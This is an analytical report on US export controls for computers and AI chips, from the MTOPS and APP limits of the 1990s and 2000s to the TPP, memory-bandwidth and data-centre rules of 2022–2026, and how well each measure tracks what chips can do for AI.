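The separate limit for military buyers is the hardest to explain. Officials couldn't tell GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS when the Stanford team had just told them that computers below 4,000 were uncontrollable. One reasonable defence is that a low limit can make officials look at a sale, even if a determined buyer could get the same machine elsewhere. But from 1996 exporters had to decide whether a buyer was military, often without the intelligence that only the government had. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, so officials were looking at far fewer sales.

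### Diversions and the Cox Committee

This arrangement soon proved weak. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, obtained IBM computers without the necessary licences. (GAO counts 17 computers, and McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16.) In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States demanded the machines back, but after two years of negotiations it settled for a Russian promise to move them to a commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

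A Sun Microsystems computer turned up in China at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the People's Liberation Army. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, one of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it without a licence in 1997. The computer went back to the United States that November.

Congress responded that same month with a provision in the annual defence act that required exporters to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of the reviewing departments objected, the sale needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on every such machine after delivery. The President could raise the notification level only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months.

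A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox made the case for going further. Its public report of May 1999 argued that Chinese buyers had got round American policy and that officials had failed to monitor the exports. The line between private companies and state enterprises in China was blurred, so a civilian sale could end up serving the armed forces. The committee also warned that Chinese users were linking less powerful computers to get more speed. It wanted:

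- tests of how far buyers could combine the computers that companies proposed to export
- a yearly intelligence assessment of the threat from computer exports to China
- lower limits for China if it refused open inspections
- an effort to persuade other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies

The Clinton administration agreed that sales to China should serve only commercial purposes and that inspections mattered. In 1998 it had obtained China's agreement to inspection visits, which China had not allowed before. But it thought visiting every site was wasteful, and in January 2002 an official told Congress that about 700 inspections were still outstanding, some for computers too old to need controls. GAO had also pointed out that an inspector can confirm that a computer is where it should be, but usually can't tell what its owner has been using it for.

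The Sarov and Changsha cases support part of the committee's argument, because advance notice gives officials a chance to recognise a weapons laboratory behind a civilian name, which a distributor in Hong Kong may be unable or unwilling to do. But the cases don't show that a lower speed limit would have worked, since someone willing to ship a computer without the required licence can do so at any threshold. The committee's warning about linked computers was also an argument against its own remedy, because a lower limit on each machine has much less effect on a country that can combine permitted ones.

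### Clusters of permitted machines

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had deliberately left clusters out of the lower bound. They accepted that nobody could control clusters, which were built from ordinary workstations, commercial networks and free software. But they doubted that a cluster was as useful as its processors' combined speed implied. Sixteen IBM workstations of about 40 MTOPS each, linked by an ordinary office network, had a nominal combined speed of 640 MTOPS. On a weather model they took four times as long as a single-processor Cray of about 500 MTOPS. Adding more than eight workstations hardly helped, because the machines spent so much time exchanging data about neighbouring parts of the atmosphere. Researchers predicted that even with a network 100 times faster, the cluster would reach only half the Cray's speed.

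Other work is easy to divide among computers. A codebreaker trying every key to a cipher can give each computer a share of the keys, and the computers hardly need to communicate. The team therefore concluded that codebreaking, one of the main reasons for the controls during the Cold War, could no longer justify a limit on computer speed. About two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could also run, more or less adequately, on clusters or networks of computers whose export could not be controlled.

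Three years later, a follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, was more pessimistic. It concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The researchers found many military applications but had trouble finding any that strongly met all three premises. The premises were that the application was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue it effectively, and that the country would be severely held back without computers that governments could still control. The researchers again asked the government which countries could use such computers for which purposes, and again received few answers.

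By 2000 clusters had become much faster. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. In August 2000 the government set the limit for tier 3 countries at 28,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could assemble two and a half times the permitted performance from parts that needed no licence. India, a tier 3 country, already had clusters, and one Indian centre on the Entity List for its links to weapons programmes was advertising its own design.

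The 70,000 figure should be treated with caution, because MTOPS are a poor measure of clusters and the weather model shows that rated speed can far exceed useful speed. Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. But the scientists also said that people in China and India had the skills to build clusters and were solving the same kinds of technical problems as the American laboratories. A government determined to design weapons can pay for the extra labour. GAO was therefore right that limits on single machines could not keep these countries below 28,000 MTOPS for work that is easily divided among machines, though it had less evidence about other work.

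The administration expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so it set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. This estimate of the lower bound ignored clusters, and the administration did not base the limit on the other bound, the speed at which important military applications began.

The law required the President to tell Congress about every potential military use of computers up to the new limit and how those uses would affect American security. GAO counted 22 uses in the August 2000 report, but the Stanford follow-up had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The shortfall is striking, though the larger number overstates the effect of the new limit. It is based on the computers Americans happened to use for each application, and the F-117A shows that these can be far more powerful than the minimum needed.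 The President also failed to discuss the security consequences of even the 22 uses, which is harder to excuse.

### For and against keeping the measure

By early 2001 three reviews had called for an end to MTOPS. GAO argued that the measure depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate, the number of steps it takes per second. It left out the speed of memory and of the links between a computer's parts. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that ratings could already differ from actual performance by a factor of two. GAO also published a list of possible replacements and asked for a panel of experts to study them.

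In April 2001 the think tank CSIS went further and argued that the controls should be dropped. It said that high-performance computing no longer came mainly from single machines, so no measure of a machine could be adequate. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought that existing controls on software worked better than MTOPS. That makes some sense, because programs for designing weapons are much rarer than computers that can run them, although programs are also far easier to copy.

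President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law.

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders of MTOPS argued that it gave exporters and officials a common way to classify any computer, that the government could raise the limit as technology advanced, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none while nobody had a clearly superior one. The controls also seem to have cost little by 2004. Applications for licences to sell computer equipment, software and technology to China came to about $35 million in the 2004 fiscal year, while the United States exported $780 million worth of computers and components there in 2004.

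This is a good answer to the complaint that MTOPS ranked computers badly, because a limit doesn't need a perfect ranking to make officials look at the few most powerful machines, and a better formula could improve the ranking. But it doesn't address clustering. If a buyer can link any number of permitted machines, rating each one more accurately doesn't help, and the government would need another reason to believe that single large machines were still worth controlling.

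### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments compared their own needs and benchmark tests with what was on the market. They concluded that the systems that mattered most, and that governments could still control, were expensive ones made to order. There were two main kinds. One used vector processors, which apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers and stay fast on many scientific problems. The other used large numbers of ordinary processors connected by a specially designed network.

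MTOPS failed to separate these machines from cheap ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the short operations in ordinary chips could make a system's scientific capability appear up to twice as high as it was, while the formula arguably underrated vector supercomputers. Officials considered counting processors instead, or including the speed of the memory and the network. They rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or because exporters would have had to disclose even more confidential design data. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006.

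APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak rate in teraflops, or trillions of such operations per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Officials based the weights on the share of peak speed that different machines reached on real programs, and the Bureau calls 0.3 "a rough approximation". A vector machine therefore reaches the limit at a third of the peak speed that other machines need.

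Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through several computers. One is the Cray XT3, which links ordinary AMD processors through a network of Cray's own design:

1. Each processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle, so *R* is 0.0052 teraflops.
2. It is not a vector processor, so it contributes 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT.
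3. A machine with 1,024 processors has an APP of 1,024 × 0.00156, or about 1.6 WT.

The limit in 2006 was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), so exporting this machine to China required a licence. An XT3 would have exceeded the limit once it had 481 processors.

The same guide rates a cluster of servers, each with four processors of the same speed, linked by Ethernet, the standard office network. The rules don't add together the performance of machines that communicate over common commercial networks, so the cluster has the APP of one server, 0.00624 WT, however many servers it contains. A cluster of 1,024 servers has 4,096 processors, but a Cray XT3 with the same number has an APP of about 6.4 WT, more than 1,000 times as high.

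Some of that difference is real for a problem that needs constant communication, but for codebreaking it is almost entirely an artefact of the rule. The new formula thus corrected the ranking of single machines but left clusters uncounted, as officials had generally done under MTOPS. Leaving them out was at least consistent with what governments could enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the 0.75 WT limit partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

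Like its predecessor, the limit has risen as commercial computers have become faster. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 WT, effective 14 March 2023, and it appears not to have changed since. Wassenaar members had noticed that servers with 32 processor sockets, which banks and hospitals wanted for their databases, were approaching the old limit, and they expected the increase to leave room for a few years' growth. The Bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, which suggests that the limit affected few sales. The limit also does little to keep China from having large scientific computers, since China builds its own, such as LineShine.

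APP is still in use alongside the newer rules for AI. Exporters must state the APP of a controlled computer when they apply for a licence, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026. But APP ignores short operations, which made sense for machines that simulate aircraft and nuclear explosions, so it can't rank the hardware that governments now worry about most. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it performs the 8-bit and 16-bit operations on which AI runs.

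## What do the current criteria for AI chips measure?

The current measures for AI chips count the low-precision operations that APP ignores. BIS has changed these measures repeatedly since October 2022, adding limits on memory, manufacturing and, in November 2026, on the total computing that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. Each number is a proxy for something an exporter can't find on a data sheet, usually how useful a chip is for training or running AI models.

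### The 2022 limits on processing and interconnect

In October 2022 BIS created entry 3A090 for chips that met two conditions. The chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. The first condition was a proxy for how fast one chip could do AI arithmetic, and the second for how well thousands of chips could train a model together.

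Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, matches these limits almost exactly. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 624 by the bit length of 8 gives 4,992. Its interconnect runs at 600 GB/s. Officials seem to have set the limits specifically to restrict this chip.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it with the A800 by slowing the interconnect. The H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same change, did three times as much arithmetic as the A100 and still needed no licence under this entry.

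The 2022 rules also restricted chips going into supercomputers in China. They defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second (or twice as many 32-bit ones) within 41,600 cubic feet. The volume limit was presumably meant to stop a company's scattered machines from counting as one computer.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

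The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the interconnect condition in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. Two measures took its place. The first is Total Processing Performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of an AI model's computation. Each step is counted as two operations on data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

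The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,824, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832. The results are nearly equal because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, and the chip's speed doubles when the bit length halves. A 16-bit operation counts for a quarter as much as a 64-bit one in TPP, but counted for half as much in MTOPS.

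Exporters must use a chip's speed for dense arithmetic, in which it performs every multiplication. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if programmers arrange a model's parameters in a set pattern, and makers often advertise this higher speed. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, twice its dense speed.

Performance density is the other measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

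A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. The area includes only processing circuits with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers have used in advanced processors since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

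Performance density is a proxy for how advanced a chip's design and manufacturing are. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise have built the same system from many small, advanced chips, each below the TPP limit. The same problem with clusters made MTOPS unworkable, and density is meant to address it by restricting individual chips.

The two measures combine into four bands:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
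|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Applications to send 3A090.a chips to China faced a presumption of denial. For 3A090.b chips, an exporter could notify BIS 25 days ahead and ship if BIS did not object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. This exemption covered most gaming hardware but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285.

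The A100 has a die area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04, just above the 5.92 threshold. If Nvidia split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so each would still fall under 3A090.a. If it split the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside every band. The buyer would then need four chips to replace each A100 and would lose time passing data between them. The density threshold therefore doesn't close the gap for small chips, but it makes the gap harder to exploit.

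A designer can also stay out of the bands by using a large die that does little arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, and at that TPP the controls would have applied only at a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia could export it to China without a licence until April 2025.

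### Memory stacks and transistor counts

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside a processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the list in December 2024, as 3A090.c. The control applies when memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or its package, exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

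An HBM3 stack, the type used in the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from a square 11 millimetres across, or 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. In effect, the entry bans a type of product and uses a performance threshold to define that type.

The entry was aimed at Chinese companies that could design AI processors but had trouble getting memory for them, so it excludes memory already packaged with a processor. For some months, a Chinese buyer could import an H20 with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth without a licence, but could not import its memory stacks separately without one.

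The next rule dealt with foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry knows the size of a die and the process used to make it, but it largely relies on the customer to tell it what the finished chip can do, and the customer can lie. Researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

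The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that any processor made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The foundry can overcome this presumption if the government has approved or authorised the designer, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company packages it. From 2027, the transistor limit is somewhat higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying its process's transistor density by the area of the die.

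The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so both are well above the threshold. Transistor count is a crude proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy for usefulness in AI. Apple's M3 Max, for example, is a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors. But the foundry can work out the transistor count for itself, which it can't easily do with TPP, and established designers like Apple can use the other route. A crude test that an honest foundry can check is probably better here than an exact one that depends on what the customer reports.

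### The April 2025 letter on the H20

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The limits were reportedly 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for the interconnect, or 1,700 GB/s for both together. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the memory limit.

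This was the first time that memory bandwidth had been a criterion for restricting a complete AI chip. Memory bandwidth is a proxy for the speed of running models, which is the H20's strength. TPP is mainly a proxy for the speed of training them. In July the government partly reversed its decision, telling Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20.

### The H200 decision of January 2026

The January 2026 rule, which moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review, uses both kinds of measure. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined memory bandwidth so that designers can't leave any of it out. The figure covers memory both inside and outside the processor's package, and it must include any memory traffic that the maker doesn't count as interconnect bandwidth.

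The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 bands, but it can't now design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 for Chinese customers. In practice, only a fixed set of existing products can qualify under the two limits.

The following table uses the makers' published speeds for dense 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 is included as an example of the newer Blackwell generation. The last column shows how many chips take a data centre past the 12,000,000 TPP limit of the November 2026 rule.

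| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP of 4,800 or more | Below both January 2026 limits | Chips to pass 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes | 5,068 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | 758 |
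| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No | 334 |

AMD's MI325X is only 80 points, or 0.4%, below the 21,000 limit and about 8% below the memory limit. The H200 is far below both. Officials evidently set the limit to keep the AMD chip, which the rule names, under it. No chip in the table falls between the MI325X and the B200, so a limit of 25,000 or 30,000 would have treated all six chips the same way. The number therefore reflects a decision about which products to sell, not a level of computing at which a military danger begins. In this it is much like the list of about ten named supercomputers that the United States and Japan used in the 1980s.

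The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and improves only the memory, so the two chips have the same TPP. A rule based only on processing performance would apply equally to both.

### Conditions on selling the H200

An exporter also has to meet conditions on quantity. Under the rule, the total TPP of a model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP of that model shipped to American customers for use in the United States since it came out. CNAS estimates what this allows:

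1. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by the end of 2025.
2. About 85% of them went to American customers, or 1.7 million.
3. Half of that is 850,000.
4. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, for a total of roughly 890,000.

That is a little over 14 billion TPP, which CNAS estimates is nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. The estimate depends on sales by model, which Nvidia doesn't publish, and it is a ceiling rather than a forecast. It assumes that the government approves only the H200 and the MI325X. If officials also approved the H100 and the other eligible chips, the ceiling would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. The ceiling for the H200 itself will hardly change, because American buyers have moved to newer chips.

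The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. CNAS doubts that any exporter can honestly certify this. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as the Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. Military and intelligence users may not have the chips or access them remotely, and the Chinese buyer must explain how it screens its own customers. The exporter must also list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

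The American laboratory that tests the chips before export needs to examine only a sample of each shipment. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of packaged memory, although the rule sets no limit on the last two. Interconnect bandwidth was one of the two criteria in 2022, but now it only has to be declared.

The testing also lets the US government collect 25% of the price. President Trump had promised to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff, and go on to China after the test. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm alert, chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff.

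The tariff is narrower than the export rule, although Morgan Lewis describes the two as having the same performance thresholds. The President's proclamation applies the tariff to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, or with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. These criteria were plainly written to describe two products, the H200 and the MI325X respectively. The H100 meets neither set because its memory is slower.

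CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", partly because Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces and the security services. The argument is convincing for the conditions on who uses the chips, because a Chinese cloud company is unlikely to report a military customer to Washington. But the claim goes too far for the conditions on quantity and performance, which American officials can check before the chips leave the United States. CNAS is also right that the government can change the policy at any time.

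Oddly, the rule lets a company in Shanghai apply for H200s under case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. On the Chinese side, CNAS reported in January that customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while the government had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary".

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

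None of these criteria limits how much computing a Chinese company can rent abroad. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally keeps the old principle but gets round much of it in practice. The licence requirement still applies to the chips, but it now depends on what the data centre will do with them. A seller needs a licence if it knowingly supplies a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing in total to companies based in Macau and D:5 countries. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability,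 so a seller can't escape the requirement simply by not asking.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824, and one more exceeds the limit of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit also applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. An operator can't stay under it by spreading the chips over several connected buildings.

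Aggregate TPP counts every chip in full, however slow the links between them, which is the opposite of how APP treats clusters. It is therefore the first of these measures that a buyer can't get around just by using more of a weaker chip. It overstates what poorly connected chips can do together, but that seems better than understating it, because many uses of AI divide easily among machines.

However, adding up TPP favours chips like the H20. A data centre can supply a Chinese customer with either 5,067 H20s or 757 H100s without exceeding the limit, and the H20s would have about eight times the total memory bandwidth.

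The Bureau says it is concerned about computing on a scale that can train or run advanced models. For training, 12,000,000 TPP is a low limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 259 million. The 758 H100s that fit under the limit would need about four years to do the same work at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The limit is much closer to the computing needed to run large models, or adapt existing ones, than to that needed to train a frontier model from scratch.

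A Chinese company needs a licence to import even one H200, but it can rent several hundred without a licence from a data centre in a country such as Japan.

Officials review applications for these data centres case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Systems that recommend products or posts in online shops and on social media are exempt, because the Bureau thinks they pose less of a threat. An operator can quickly switch the same chips to another task, so the exemption depends on someone checking what the chips are doing.

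### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. In return, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers there.

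The rule narrows the ways to overcome the 2025 presumption for chips that foundries make for other designers. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

The 2026 rule also formally ends most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with the easiest terms for close allies and limits on quantity for most other countries. Those limits were also set by adding up the chips' TPP. Most countries could each have received about 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and a single buyer could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The 2026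 rule also uses TPP, but counts what Chinese companies use rather than what a country imports.

A licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips remains, as does the worldwide foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The control list no longer includes the parameters of advanced AI models. Licence requirements for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, return to roughly what they were before 2025.

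The Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally writes its own rules, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. It took effect before the public could comment. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use it to comment on the size of the threshold and how data centres are to add up their computing.

BIS appears not to have changed any of the criteria since 19 November. Companies reacted quickly. In the 4 December newsletter *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also expect Congress to take up further restrictions. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue doing so.

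## Do those criteria still track what a chip can do for AI?

Total Processing Performance (TPP), the main criterion for AI chips, measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. It predicts fairly well how fast a chip can train a model, but much less well how fast the chip can run one. Running models matters more than it did when BIS wrote the first AI chip rules in 2022, because newer models work through a problem at length before they answer. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, so chips under a fixed limit can do more each year.

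### Training and running the same model

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes (GB). Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Training this model on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models, would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could do this in 18 days and 10,000 H20s in 123 days.

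The H100s are 6.7 times as fast as the H20s, which matches the ratio of the two chips' total processing performance (TPP). The match is looser in practice because chips reach different shares of their peak speed. Somala's *Ban the H20* puts the usual share at 30–50% in training, so TPP can mislead somewhat, but not by a factor of seven. Chips typically reach only about 10% when generating text.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain why. A chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a phase that engineers call prefill. It can use each parameter for many tokens after reading it from memory, so arithmetic is often the limit, as in training. In the next phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the parameters again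 for every token. For a single user, then, the upper limit is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

The H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, which gives 48 tokens per second for the 70 GB model. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, which gives 57 tokens per second. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but is 19% faster at this task.

Operators rarely give a whole chip to one user, though. When a chip serves many users at once, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, so arithmetic eventually becomes the limit as users are added, and this happens with far fewer users on the H20. But each conversation also has its own cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip rereads for every new token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, serving more users doesn't reduce this reading per user, because they don't share a cache.

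The table below compares eight-chip servers running the same model with their memory full of conversations. It uses peak speeds and ignores the time chips lose communicating with one another. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, 1 GB of cache holds about 6,000 tokens.

| Cache per conversation | Eight H100s, tokens per second | Eight H20s, tokens per second | What limits the H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
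| 1 GB | 23,900 | 16,900 | Arithmetic |
| 10 GB | 2,400 | 2,900 | Memory bandwidth |

The H100s produce about 40% more text than the H20s in short conversations, but the H20s produce about 20% more in long ones. Both results are far from the 6.7-fold H100 advantage that one would expect from TPP.

Software can change which chip is ahead. Somala writes that a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek reduces the cache by more than 90%. In this example, that would shrink a conversation's cache from 10 GB to less than 1 GB and put the H100s ahead. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models many combinations of chips and AI systems, similarly finds that arithmetic rarely limits decode, but that it can for DeepSeek's V3 model with many users and short conversations.

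But conversations have been getting longer. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, multi-step tasks carried out by AI agents now make up most of the work of running models. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore introduced an index for the research group Epoch AI that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running agents had grown much faster than 8-bit arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6 times. An official who added up TPP would have missed much of that growth.

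TPP also leaves out software and reliability. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three quarters of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed and almost the same memory bandwidth. Yet Somala reports that DeepSeek got only 60% of the H100's performance when running models on it, even after tuning its software for the chip.

### Chips designed to the limits

Nvidia has designed chips for China to fit each version of the rules, mostly by cutting what the rules measured and keeping the rest.

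| Chip | Rule | What Nvidia cut | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022 | Interconnect, from 600 to 400 GB/s | AI arithmetic and memory |
| H800 | 2022 | Interconnect, from 900 to 400 GB/s | AI arithmetic and memory |
| H20 | 2023 | 85% of the H100's AI arithmetic and nearly all its 64-bit arithmetic | Interconnect, with larger and faster memory |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming card) | 2023 | About 11% of its processing cores | Memory |

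The A800 and H800 lost very little, because a slower interconnect matters mainly when thousands of chips train a model together, and engineers can hide part of the delay by having chips calculate while they wait for data. The H20 lost most of its value for training. Tom's Hardware puts it at 34 to 67 times slower than the H100 in 64-bit work. It is therefore a poor chip for the physics simulations that worried officials in the 1990s. The 64-bit cut followed from the TPP formula, which takes the highest result at any bit length. The H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and 67 × 64 is 4,288, well above the H20's limit of 2,400.

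Nvidia redesigned its chips quickly. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect, that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. It also found that the H20 was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, close to the calculation above.

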